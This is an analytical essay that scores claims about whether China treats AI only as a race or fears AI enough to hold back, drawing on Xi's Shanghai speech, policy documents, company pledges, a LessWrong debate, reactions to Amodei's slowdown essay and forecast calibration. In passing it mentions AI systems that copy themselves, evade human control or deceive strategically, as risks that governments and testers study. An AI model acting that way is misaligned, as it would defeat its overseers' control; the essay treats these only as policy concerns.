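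The party leadership's call for AI oversight at the Third Plenum in July 2024 lies between the two. It carried the authority of the whole leadership and probably concerned large-scale threats to the public, but it was a single clause with no details. A month later, Sheehan listed some future developments that would reveal more, such as rules requiring developers to test their models for certain risks. An even stronger signal would be a body like the British and American AI safety institutes, whose core work was testing frontier models.

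China launched its AI Safety and Development Association six months later. It only partly meets Sheehan's test, because he also wanted to know its mission, leadership and powers, and little about its work has become public. The Carnegie Endowment judged that the government backed it mainly to take part in international discussions, and that its creation was a victory for a group of Chinese experts who had long warned of catastrophic risks. The government's backing is therefore better evidence that it wanted to join those discussions than that it feared severe risk.

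The Carnegie researchers proposed the World AI Conference of July 2025 as a test of how seriously top leaders would engage with frontier AI safety and whether concrete commitments would follow. Premier Li Qiang told the conference that AI development must be weighed against its security risks and that a global consensus was urgently needed, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025). Li addressed risk in general terms, and his remark came with no commitment about frontier models.

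### Xi's speech in Shanghai

A year later Xi attended the conference in person for the first time (Vaid, 2026, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*). He said that AI must always remain under human control and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Near the end of his remarks he asked for constant improvement in measures "to forestall loss of control".

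In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote that this was Xi's first known mention of a loss of control specific to AI. In January he had given a similar warning at a Politburo study session, but about future technologies in general. She pointed out that the usual official word, "controllability" (可控), can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. "Loss of control" (失控) is harder to interpret in those ways. Xi's premier and foreign minister had already mentioned the danger by 2024.

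Arcesati still doubted that the leaders worried about misalignment in AI safety researchers' sense of the word. In an essay published in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech, human control seemed to include preserving people's judgment and power in a world full of AI. That concern is closer to "passive" loss of control, in which people gradually hand over decisions, than to a system escaping from its developers.

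Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote that Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end or mention it in a list, whereas Xi gave it a prominent place in the speech and distinguished between "inherent and secondary" risks. Arcesati thought that "inherent" might refer to flaws in the design of models. But both were interpreting two adjectives that a speechwriter could have chosen for other reasons.

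Most of the speech was about development and diplomacy. The first of Xi's four main points was growth through open innovation, and the second was safety. Right after calling for human control, he objected to "overstretching" national security in AI, Beijing's usual term for American chip restrictions. He also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programs and celebrated the opening in Shanghai of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which he had promoted the year before. The speech is the best evidence so far that China's top leader recognizes loss of control as a danger, but it is also evidence that he wants Chinese AI to spread around the world.

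### Forty-four documents compared

A few quotations can support almost any view of Chinese priorities, so a systematic comparison is valuable. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and six co-authors, including Ding, analysed 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, collected in April 2024, in their original languages. They excluded international declarations to see what each country tells its domestic audience, which makes their sample more useful here than a set of summit texts.

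They read each document line by line and marked 430 passages that mentioned a risk or a way of governing AI. Their categories came from a taxonomy developed at CSET, to which they added "dangerous capabilities". Two authors then independently judged the overlap between the countries on each topic and resolved any disagreements through discussion. They called the overlap strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there was some agreement but also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

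- **Strong overlap:** On risks, the two countries agreed most about systems that are unreliable or that tell users too little about how they work. On governance, they agreed about using AI to improve safety and about consulting a range of interested groups.
- **Moderate overlap:** The risks here were poor robustness, bias, models that nobody can explain, weak cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities. The governance methods included model evaluations, adversarial testing, outside audits, licensing and watermarks.
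- **Weak overlap:** Privacy was the only risk in this group. The governance methods included risk assessments, disclosure, legal liability and controls on data or computing power.

The topics with strong overlap would matter for any commercial software, so agreement on them is weak evidence of agreement about severe risk. In the most relevant category, dangerous capabilities, the authors found fairly strong agreement about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, although American documents mentioned them more often. A Chinese standards committee included chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 draft of a safety standard but removed them from a later draft.

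Chinese institutions also tended to treat such dangers as a problem of content. A state-linked think tank tested whether models would give out information on hazardous chemicals, but put this in the same category as gambling and pornography, which it later renamed "bottom lines/red lines". In its 2023 executive order on AI, the Biden administration instead asked whether AI makes such a weapon easier to build than the internet alone does. A model could pass a test for forbidden content and still help a skilled chemist. The authors found some Chinese concern about AI systems that copy themselves or evade human control, but far more discussion of them in the United States.

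The study did not formally measure how consistently different people coded the passages. The researchers found the government documents through a policy database and Concordia AI's 2023 report *State of AI Safety in China*. Concordia promotes AI safety, so it is likely to list documents that mention safety. The American side of the comparison relied heavily on Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, so some of the overlap was with a policy that is no longer in force.

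The choice of documents matters most for the race-only claim. Party and state bodies wrote only 82 of the 241 Chinese passages, or 34%, while companies wrote 115. The executive branch wrote 161 of the 189 American passages, or 85%. The study therefore largely compares Chinese companies with the American government, and it is better evidence about what people in China's AI sector discuss than about what the country's leaders think. Because the authors looked for documents about governing AI, the sample also can't show how Chinese leaders weigh safety against growth.

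### The best case for the race-only claim

China's spending and targets show that AI development has priority over safety, but they don't prove that China treats AI only as a race, because American companies and governments also spend far more on building AI than on making it safe. The 2017 plan had numerical targets for industry and none for safety. A month before it appeared, the city of Tianjin alone announced a $5 billion fund for AI, according to Ding, and the central government was encouraging companies to buy chip technology abroad. The drive for chips has continued, and in 2018 Xi said that China must have core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". No known Chinese spending on AI safety is remotely comparable in size.

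A defender of the claim could also argue that if most of China's AI rules are about content, then China regulates the output of AI systems and has done little about the systems themselves. Lu wrote in July 2026 that China still imposed only "modest requirements" on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other products are built. That is a serious point about severe risk, but the content rules are still evidence that China's leaders care about more than winning.

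The defender could also treat talk of safety as part of the contest. The 2017 Tencent book called for China to go from follower to leader in AI legislation and regulation, and Ding took this to mean that leading on ethics would win China the strategic high ground. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies center at Tsinghua University, makes a similar charge against the Americans, arguing that their emphasis on "existential risks" draws attention to Silicon Valley's own systems and that assessing AI risk has become "strategic gamesmanship". Lu thinks that as Chinese models approach the frontier, Beijing has more reason to show foreign customers and governments that it shares their concerns.

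Open models may be the best evidence for the claim. Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall them. Xi endorsed open-source AI again at a conference in Shanghai that coincided with the Chinese company Moonshot AI's announcement of its powerful Kimi K3 model. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China wrote that Beijing wasn't ready to abandon openness, "safety concerns notwithstanding", because it offered a rare chance to make the world dependent on Chinese technology. Leaders who were very afraid of losing control of AI would probably have been more hesitant.

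These arguments make a good case that China puts development first, but they don't show that it treats AI only as a race. If defenders of that claim explain every rule, institute and speech as a move in the race, nothing could refute it. To make it testable, they would have to name something that a government interested only in winning would not do. An obvious example is restricting its own companies for reasons unrelated to the race, which China has been doing since 2022.

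### Verdicts

The table uses evidence up to early December 2026. It splits the strict claim into two versions, because someone who says China ignores the dangers of AI may mean all of them or only the most severe.

| Claim | Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Only a race: China's leaders give no weight to any danger from AI. | Fails if binding rules restrict Chinese companies because of a danger the leaders see in AI. | Failed |
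| Only a race, as far as loss of control is concerned. | Fails if top leaders have both named this danger and adopted a measure obliging someone to act against it; holds up in part if they have done only one of these. | Held up in part |
| Mainly a race. | Holds up if leaders put development ahead of safety and do so chiefly to beat the United States; holds up in part if the evidence supports only one of these. | Held up in part |
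| A race to AGI in particular. | Holds up if the state has made it a goal to build human-level general AI before the United States does, and has committed resources to it; fails if its plans and spending show that it has not. | Cannot be scored |

The broad version of the claim that China treats AI only as a race was plainly false by 2023, though it had some justification in 2018, when there were official warnings about AI but no AI-specific rules binding companies.

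The verdict on loss of control is the same as for August 2025, although the evidence is stronger now that Xi has named the danger himself. There is still no known rule that requires Chinese developers to address it. The claim would fail if, for example, regulators made the circuit breakers compulsory.

The view that China treats AI as "mainly a race" contains two claims, and people often prove one and assume the other. There is strong evidence for the claim that China puts development before safety. Sheehan reports that Chinese policy advisers often repeat an old party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

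It is less clear that rivalry is their main reason. Ding thought in 2018 that economic benefit was the "primary, immediate driving force" behind Chinese AI, and in 2025 the Carnegie researchers also described growth as the immediate priority. China's population is ageing and its growth is slowing, so it would want AI even without American competition. The two motives usually lead to the same policies, so it is difficult to tell which is stronger.

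Sheehan's forecast has held up better than the view that China had to choose between racing to develop AI and worrying about its risks. In August 2024 he predicted that catching up would remain a top priority and that work on safety would "likely rise in tandem". Since then China has published two versions of its governance framework and founded the association, Xi has warned of a loss of control, and Chinese companies have moved closer to the frontier.

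The claim about AGI lacks evidence and depends partly on how a Chinese term is translated. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to developing 通用人工智能 and, in the same sentence, to preventing its risks. The phrase can mean AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, which includes any modern chatbot. Translating it as AGI can therefore make an ordinary industrial policy look like a race for superintelligence. The 2017 plan set no target for human-level AI, and Xi set no such goal in his Shanghai speech. Jake Sullivan also had the impression that the Chinese were less "AGI-pilled" than the Americans.

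Some Chinese companies want to build AGI, and DeepSeek has named it as its goal. But people who speak of China's race to AGI usually mean the state. Sam Altman did when he spoke of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", and nothing in the public record supports his claim. The original Manhattan Project was secret, though, and published plans can't rule out a secret Chinese one.

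## Scoring the claim that China fears AI and will hold back

The opposite error is easier to trace to named people. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* is a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many members believe that advanced AI could kill everyone. It appeared after DeepSeek's R1 model surprised the West in January 2025. The author had collected "bad predictions on China and AI" by prominent members of the community and complained that hardly anyone had admitted being wrong.

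In the comments, the author reduced the failure to one "narrow prediction", that "the ccp [Chinese Communist Party] is scared of AI". But most of the quotations that commenters later argued about are on other subjects.

### Misses about capability and misses about caution

Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner, said on a podcast that there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". When a post criticized the remark, he replied that it was two years old, that only Americans had been stoking a race to AGI when he made it, and that others had joined since. He compared the criticism to using the 2008 recession to mock someone who said in 2006 that there was no recession.

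His defence is partly right, since a description only covers the time when it was made. But a claim about risk is also a claim about the future, and Chinese developers have since come much closer to the frontier. Moonshot AI, for example, claimed world-class results on several benchmarks for Kimi K3, its July 2026 model. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the United States accuses Moonshot of "distilling" American models, which means training its own model on their answers. If so, Moonshot may be better at following than leading, but its model is still powerful.

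A member who posts as Eva_B wrote that China had "neither the resources nor any interest" in competing with the United States to develop AGI. The claim about resources proved wrong, although Chinese developers are still short of chips. The claim about interest proved wrong for companies such as DeepSeek, which has named AGI as its goal, but nobody outside the leadership can say whether it holds for the Chinese state. Even if the state has no interest in competing, that would not show that it fears AI.

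The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the appendix had quoted him out of context. He had been writing about a 793-page report by an American commission. A member of the commission had told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the report, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He had added that he was not claiming China wasn't racing. His remark was about missing evidence, so the appendix was wrong to list it as a failed prediction.

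Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist whom Lovely had quoted approvingly, had argued that Chinese researchers preferred safe, incremental work but could follow up brilliantly once the government set a clear target. Lovely thought this was compatible with DeepSeek's success. But he conceded that Gwern's claim that nobody in China was investing in an AI arms race had held up less well. Gwern had attributed the lack of investment to complacency, since he thought the Chinese expected to catch up later.

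Only two of the disputed statements are about caution. One commenter summarized a quotation from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI safety movement, as saying that China would prefer narrow AI, which the party can control, to general AI. Another thought the list's main prediction was that the party's love of stability would keep China from building unsafe AGI first, and didn't see why that was wrong.

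| Statement | Subject | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| There is no appreciable risk from non-Western countries. | Capability | Failed |
| China lacks the resources to compete on AGI. | Capability | Failed |
| China has no interest in competing on AGI. | Ambition | Failed for companies, cannot be scored for the state |
| The party would rather have narrow AI that it can control. | Caution | Cannot be scored |
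| The party's love of stability means China won't be first to build unsafe AGI. | Caution | Cannot be scored |

The judgments that clearly failed were about what Chinese companies could do or wanted to do. The statements about caution cannot be scored. Some describe a preference without saying what the party would do about it, and others have no deadline and don't define "unsafe".

The post linked the two subjects by arguing that the Chinese had not paused, so the case for pausing had evidently failed to persuade them. The lack of a pause is weak evidence of this, because even a worried government would seldom stop on its own while its rival continued. An early commenter pointed out that people had been wrong to think Chinese AI was too far behind to matter, but that the post's claim that China would not follow a Western slowdown was still only a theory.

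The author also made the kind of mistake the post was written to expose. In one comment, the author called "the CCP prioritizes censorship" a prediction that was by then "demonstrably untrue". But the Chinese standard of March 2025 had put political content first among the dangers to test for. Censorship had not stopped Chinese companies from building good models, but that is a separate question from whether the CCP prioritized it.

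The author asked Lovely what evidence would change his mind. Lovely answered that a government racing to AGI would probably take some dramatic step, such as moving large amounts of computing power into projects it owned or had under contract. The author replied that China was "by some measures" already winning and that a race didn't require central investment. They therefore missed a chance to agree on a criterion before the next surprising development.

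### Concern, convergence and limits

"China is taking AI safety seriously" can mean at least three things, and each goes further than the one before:

- **Concern:** China's leaders think AI could do serious harm.
- **Convergence:** they worry about the same severe dangers as Western specialists and favour similar precautions.
- **Limits:** they would give up something they want from AI in order to reduce those dangers.

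Tse argued for the first in Time in August 2025, writing that AI safety had become a political priority in China and that for its leaders safety "isn't a constraint; it's a prerequisite". Treating safety as a prerequisite need not mean restraint. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang's remark about brakes, which Tse quoted in support, is about being able to accelerate with confidence, and a government could act on it by investing in safety and speeding up at the same time.

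On diplomacy, the summary of his May 2024 Carnegie Council podcast with Kwan Yee Ng only called international coordination "quite possible". That would be true even if coordination produced only the incident channel of September 2026.

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, claims that China has "consistently signaled a willingness to engage" since at least 2017, and that its list of quotations demonstrates a "desire to coordinate". These claims are about diplomacy and don't cover what China would agree to. MIRI campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it has a strong interest in whether China would join one. A reader who knows this could easily take the memo as a sign that China would accept a halt.

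The evidence consists mostly of what people have said. Several of the 12 items in the July edition quote scholars who don't speak for the government, and four feature the same scientist, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He signed a public call to pause giant AI experiments in 2023 and has told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, but it would be wrong to infer Beijing's views from his.

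Still, some official statements are striking. In July 2023, months before Bletchley, China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. This is hard to interpret as a remark about censorship.

The memo also improved between editions. In April MIRI relied on an article in The Economist that read the Third Plenum's clause on AI *anquan* as a sign that Xi took the "doomers" seriously. By July it had replaced the article with Xi's own words in Shanghai about forestalling a loss of control, which are better evidence than a journalist's interpretation. But it left out Xi's objection, in the same speech, to "overstretching" national security in AI. It also left out the texts that China declined in Seoul in 2024, which count against the word "consistently".

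Jack Clark made the convergence claim most directly when he wrote that China cares about "the same safety risks as us". In a more cautious commentary, Tsinghua CISS sees signs that the two countries are "beginning to converge" on the importance of AI safety and security. Its evidence is that the heads of leading AI developers in both countries had begun to speak more openly about preparing for AGI. Two governments could both consider AI security important but have different dangers in mind.

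### What Chinese companies promised and did

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Zhipu AI signed in Seoul in May 2024, are a good test because they include a conditional promise to hold back. The signatories said they would publish a framework for managing severe risks, set thresholds for unacceptable danger, and not develop or release a model if they couldn't keep it below those thresholds.

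AI Frontiers' 2025 article *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that none of the Chinese companies that had signed these commitments had fulfilled them. This is the strongest single finding against the view that China's developers are ready to accept limits. But as of December 2026 it is more than a year old, and no later public check of the Chinese signatories is known, so anyone citing it should give its date.

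In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge that closely resembled the Seoul text. They could renew it at the World AI Conference in July 2025, in a version that put slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks. AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round. A missing signature can have many causes, as China's own record at summits shows. But DeepSeek had signed the first version and did more than any other company to change foreign opinions of Chinese AI, so its absence is at least a reason not to treat the pledge as the settled view of Chinese industry.

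The Shanghai AI Lab went beyond promises by publishing, with Concordia AI, a detailed process for monitoring and managing the risks of frontier systems, and then an analysis of what various Chinese and foreign models could do. AI Frontiers called this a significant step forward, because Chinese testers had previously paid little attention to strategic deception or to whether models could help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The lab used Inspect, the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute. Clark saw the results as a sign that Chinese evaluators were moving closer to their British and American colleagues in the risks they studied and the methods they used.

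This is evidence of convergence among specialists, and it is stronger than a speech because the work took skill and money and others can check it. It is weaker evidence of restraint. Publishing a risk analysis of other developers' models doesn't oblige those developers to do anything, and no Chinese company is known to have delayed a release because of the results. The evidence also isn't independent of the people who cite it, since Tse runs Concordia. AI Frontiers itself warned against mistaking relative progress for a high level of concern. It described Chinese safety work as far less mature than American work and frontier safety as secondary to growth.

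China's government has slowed parts of its AI industry for reasons other than fear of AI. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 the state planning agency moved against disorderly competition in AI, which gave investors reason to worry that companies would buy fewer chips and servers. Fortune interpreted the move as a sign that Beijing wanted a more calibrated approach "without slowing down overall progress". The stated concern was the orderly flow of talent and capital, though someone looking for signs of fear could mistake the move for caution about AI.

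Concern has not led China to hold back on open models either. Sheehan and Singer found that a 2025 Chinese standards roadmap reflected growing concern about the abuse of open-source models, yet Beijing still supports these models.

### The same test for Western companies

A fair assessment should apply the same test to Western developers. AI Frontiers described compliance with the Seoul commitments as "patchy" worldwide. That is better than no compliance, but if breaking a promise proves that a company doesn't care about danger, then some Western signatories don't care either. It is more reasonable to conclude that voluntary commitments are a poor measure of concern anywhere.

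The difference is clearer on restraint. Anthropic limited the release of its frontier model Mythos because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The danger was deliberate misuse, not loss of control, but no leading Chinese developer is publicly known to have held back a frontier model over a severe danger of either kind.

The difference in conduct could reflect the companies' positions as well as their attitudes. Chinese companies usually have less computing power and are trying to catch up, so they less often have a model that would be the first with a dangerous capability. A company in second place can let the leader decide whether to release a new capability. The difference might shrink if a Chinese developer took the lead.

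### Does "safety" mean the same thing?

The China Media Project objects to the convergence claim on more basic grounds, arguing that Chinese companies use the same words as Western ones to mean something different, and that the shared words hide a danger. A body that helped draft the March 2025 standard also helped write a set of sample questions, which test whether a model identifies advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power. The questions also treat Taiwan's democratization as "undermining national unity" and allow that a public artwork could be a form of terrorism. Two scientists who had co-written a paper on international AI safety with Sheehan and Singer contributed to the standard itself, so the same people can be involved in both.

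Alex Colville, who wrote the critique, asked three Chinese chatbots in English to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and answered that the government was working hard to preserve the culture of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's model suggested some programs but also praised the government's efforts. When asked about Taiwan, the model from Zhipu, which regularly sends people to international meetings on AI safety, denied that there had been any "democratization process".

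The test covered only three chatbots and a couple of questions, but the answers match the written rules. They show that political obedience is part of what Chinese companies must deliver in the name of safety. The companies may still have other worries, since a developer can train a model to avoid the subject of Taiwan and also check whether it deceives its operators.

Colville's better argument is about which risks count as catastrophic. Some Western specialists include AI that helps authoritarian governments control information and opinion. If they are right, China's *anquan* rules promote one of the dangers that AI safety is supposed to prevent. Clark's phrase "the same safety risks" then cannot apply to every catastrophic risk, though it may apply to runaway machines or biological weapons.

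The table scores the three claims on evidence up to 3 December 2026. It splits the last claim in two, because people who say China will accept limits may be describing what it already does or predicting how it would respond to an offer.

| Claim | Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Concern: China's leaders take the dangers of AI seriously. | Holds up if top leaders have named a severe danger and the state has acted on AI safety. | Held up |
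| Convergence: Chinese and Western specialists and officials worry about the same severe dangers and favour similar precautions. | Holds up in part if this is true of one group but not the other, or of some dangers only. | Held up in part |
| Limits, already: China is holding back frontier AI because it is dangerous. | Holds up if a Chinese authority or leading developer has publicly delayed, limited or cancelled a frontier system for this reason; otherwise fails. | Failed |
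| Limits, if others agree: China would join a mutual slowdown. | Holds up if Beijing accepts a concrete offer; fails if it rejects one that puts no special burden on China. | Cannot be scored |

Tse's claim that safety had become a political priority held up, and so did MIRI's claim about willingness to engage, apart from the word "consistently". The claim that China fears AI and will hold back failed. Neither Tse nor MIRI made that claim in those words, but their readers may have inferred it, since an article meant to correct the idea that China doesn't care about AI risk can leave the impression that it cares enough to stop.

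The last row has no verdict because nobody has publicly made Beijing such an offer, although many people thought in September 2026 that China had rejected one.

### "Fearmongering": 14 September 2026

On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers agreed to slow down, and he wrote that pacing AI globally would "require cooperation with China". He also described Chinese leadership in AI as a "grave danger" to Americans and everyone else, and urged Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

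When a reporter asked about the essay on Monday, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said, "Fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance", and added that this served no one's interest. He also called for open, inclusive and ethical AI development that benefits all, according to Exame's *Chefe de espionagem da China alerta que IA pode ameaçar segurança política* (2026).

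Newspapers disagreed about what he was rejecting, as their headlines show:

- The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) made the slowdown his target, although its opening paragraph says that he was responding to Amodei's call for continued chip restrictions.
- Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* made it the curbs on China.
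- The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) made it the warnings about China.

The last two are versions of the same Associated Press report, so even a single news agency's text could lead editors to different conclusions.

Guo doesn't mention a slowdown in the quoted remarks. "Confrontation" fits the chip controls, and condemning "vicious competition" would be odd if he meant that the race must go on at full speed. "Fearmongering" could refer to Amodei's fear of China, his fear of AI agents, or both. The Korea Times favours the first reading, describing Guo as rejecting "dire warnings about China", while Exame interpreted his remarks as criticism of the increasingly grave tone of American warnings in general.

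The state-run newspaper Global Times had also attacked the essay as an attempt at containment a day earlier. It conceded that the text might look like a discussion of global AI security but called it "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector". According to Exame, the editorial said the essay's true purpose was to hold back Chinese AI through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies.

Amodei's essay combined a slowdown with chip controls, so a rejection of the package doesn't show what Beijing thinks of each part. Even a government that feared AI would have had good reason to object to terms that slowed everyone down and kept the United States ahead. In the Los Angeles Times report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked: if Washington wants China's cooperation on frontier safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

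Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a government willing to join a mutual slowdown would have answered such an essay in Guo's words 80% of the time, and an unwilling one 90% of the time. Starting from 50%, his answer lowers the probability that Beijing is willing to 47%. That change is too small to score either "China refused to slow down" or "China is open to slowing down." Guo could have welcomed the part about cooperation while rejecting the rest, but the closest he came was a general call, as paraphrased by the Associated Press, for all parties to work together on AI.

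The day before Guo spoke, President Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI development, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". By the headline's standard, this was a much plainer refusal than Guo's, and it came from a head of state. Less than two weeks later, the two governments announced their channel for AI incidents, so Guo's complaint about fearmongering didn't mean that Beijing refused to discuss the dangers.

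### What the minister of state security is afraid of

That same weekend, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article about AI in the Cyberspace Administration's journal. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* called it one of Beijing's most detailed warnings about the technology. Chen wanted the government to quickly build a system to prevent and control AI risks. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), this would include stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor risks and give early warning, and specific laws on AI research, development and use.

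Chen's article is strong evidence of concern about AI. It came from the head of the country's main intelligence service, asked for new laws, and appeared in a journal whose publisher writes binding rules for AI companies. The article would be hard to explain if Guo's answer had meant that Beijing thought warnings about AI were nonsense.

But Chen's fears differ from Amodei's. He listed six risks and put political security first, warning that "hostile forces" could use AI to spread rumours and stir up conflict cheaply and on a large scale. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find and exploit software flaws, though he didn't accuse anyone of using them against China. His other worries included foreign spies, technology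 controls, laws that can't keep up and algorithms that decide battles. None of these accounts of the article mentions a loss of control, and nearly all the dangers they describe involve China's enemies using AI that works as intended.

*Șeful serviciilor secrete din China se teme că AI poate amenința puterea* (Dima, 2026) quotes Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, in Romanian as concluding that China approaches AI safety "in an adversarial manner". Gao may be generalizing too far from one official. A state security minister's job is to worry about enemies, and an American spy chief writing about AI might produce a similar list of dangers. Xi's remarks in Shanghai two months earlier are better evidence of what China's top leader considers dangerous.

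Chen also gave no sign that fear should lead China to build less. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translates him as calling innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement". Chen wanted more research on computing chips and software and, according to the Business Times, didn't mention the American calls for a slowdown. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution took his warnings to mean that Beijing must move faster to use AI to find vulnerabilities and defend itself; on this reading, fear of Mythos gives China a reason to want a similar model of its own.

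A column in Jewish World Review had argued earlier in the month that US–China talks should aim to show each side "what the other fears about AI's capabilities". Chen's article gives a fairly detailed account of China's fears. It supports the claim that China is concerned about AI and weakens the claim that the two countries fear the same things, but it provides no evidence that China will hold back. To test that, Washington would have to propose a slowdown that applied equally to both countries, without new chip controls attached, and wait for Beijing's reply.

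## Measuring calibration where forecasts carried numbers

A verdict such as "failed" doesn't distinguish a cautious guess from a confident one. Suppose two analysts had expected China to stay away from the Bletchley summit, one with 55% confidence and the other with 95%. Both would have been wrong, but the second would have had much more reason to rethink. Scoring that difference requires probabilities, which people who judge Chinese attitudes rarely give.

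### Calibration and the Brier score

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and results. To measure it, a scorer groups a forecaster's predictions by stated probability and counts how many in each group came true. A forecaster is well calibrated at 80% if about 80% of the events they called 80% likely happened. A single forecast can't show calibration, since one event either happens or doesn't.

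The *Brier score* can measure the accuracy of a single forecast. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The two analysts would have scored 0.55² = 0.30 and 0.95² = 0.90.

A good score on one question can still be luck. If the true chance of an event is q and a forecaster says p, the average score over many such events is:

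(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is the calibration error, which disappears if the forecaster states the true chance. The second part comes from the unpredictability of the events, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can't remove it. Someone who correctly puts the chance at 83% will average 0.14, scoring 0.03 when the event happens and 0.69 when it doesn't.

A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing much about the subject. Someone who gives a 50% chance to each of a hundred events, half of which happen, is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish the events that happen from those that don't.

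A forecast made only in words can't be given a Brier score or checked for calibration without guessing the probability it implies. Two days before the Bletchley summit, Chatham House called Chinese attendance "uncertain". China attended, so the Brier score would be 0.49 if "uncertain" meant 30% and 0.09 if it meant 70%. A scorer assessing calibration also can't know which probability group the forecast belongs in.

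More definite wording has the same problem. Just before Biden and Xi met in Woodside in November 2023, the South China Morning Post published *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, by Patrick, Magnier and Wang, who also expected the ban to cover the control of nuclear warheads. The meeting produced an agreement to hold talks on AI, with few details, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023). The forecast was wrong, but its Brier score could be anything from about 0.5 to nearly 1, depending on how much confidence "set to" expressed.

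A numerical forecast can be scored only if some event could settle the claim. *Assessing China's importance as an AI superpower* put 70% on the claim that the United States was "much more likely" than China to create transformative AI first. That forecast can't be scored, because no event can settle a comparison of two likelihoods. A reader suggested instead giving the probability that the United States would get there first, which could be scored one day.

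### Two good scores for nearly the same event

In May 2023 two users of Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions into a community forecast, posted the question *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023). The community gave it 83%, and it resolved yes on 28 May 2024. Four weeks before it opened, another user had posted *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026* (PeterWildeford, 2023). That one received 85% and resolved yes on 6 September 2023. The scores are:

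- **China:** (0.83 − 1)² = 0.0289
- **Any non-democracy:** (0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225

Both scores are far better than 0.25, but they amount to little more than one success, because China is not a democracy and a frontier lab there would make the second answer yes as well. The forecasters accordingly gave the broader event a slightly higher probability. The second question resolved almost nine months before the first, so either a lab in another country settled it or the people who judged the two questions applied different standards. Even so, anyone who underestimated how quickly advanced AI would spread beyond the West would probably have got both wrong.

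A third question, Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027* (2024), overlaps with these two. It opened in January 2024 with almost three years to run and resolved yes after five weeks. The community's 81% forecast scored 0.0361. Three correct forecasts at these levels are little evidence of calibration. Even if the events had been independent, perfectly calibrated forecasts would all have come true only 57% of the time (0.83 × 0.85 × 0.81 = 0.57). If the true chance of each event had been 70%, all three would still have happened about a third of the time.

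All three questions are about capability. The results count against people who thought China lacked the resources to compete, but they don't show how its government views AI risk, because a country can have a frontier lab whether or not its government fears AI.

### When the percentages date from

Metaculus displays one undated percentage for each of these questions, most likely the last forecast before the question resolved. Scoring that forecast would make forecasters look better at prediction than they were, because by then they may have read the news that decides the question. Metaculus also lists a "spot scoring time" two days after each question opened, on 1 June 2023 for China and 4 May for non-democracies. The forecasts from those dates would be a fairer basis for a score.

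The platform's scores give a partial check on calibration. The baseline score averages 100 × (1 + log₂ p) over the time a question is open, where p is the probability given to the outcome that occurred. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0, and constant certainty in the correct outcome scores 100.

In 2024 Metaculus asked whether a Chinese frontier model would turn out to have been trained on American cloud computers. It displays a forecast of 15% and the result "no", which gives a Brier score of 0.0225. But the forecasters were far less sure for much of the year. The community's baseline score was 40.4, whereas a constant forecast of 15% would have scored about 77. A constant forecast of 34% would have scored roughly what the community did, and its Brier score would have been about five times as bad as the one for 15%.

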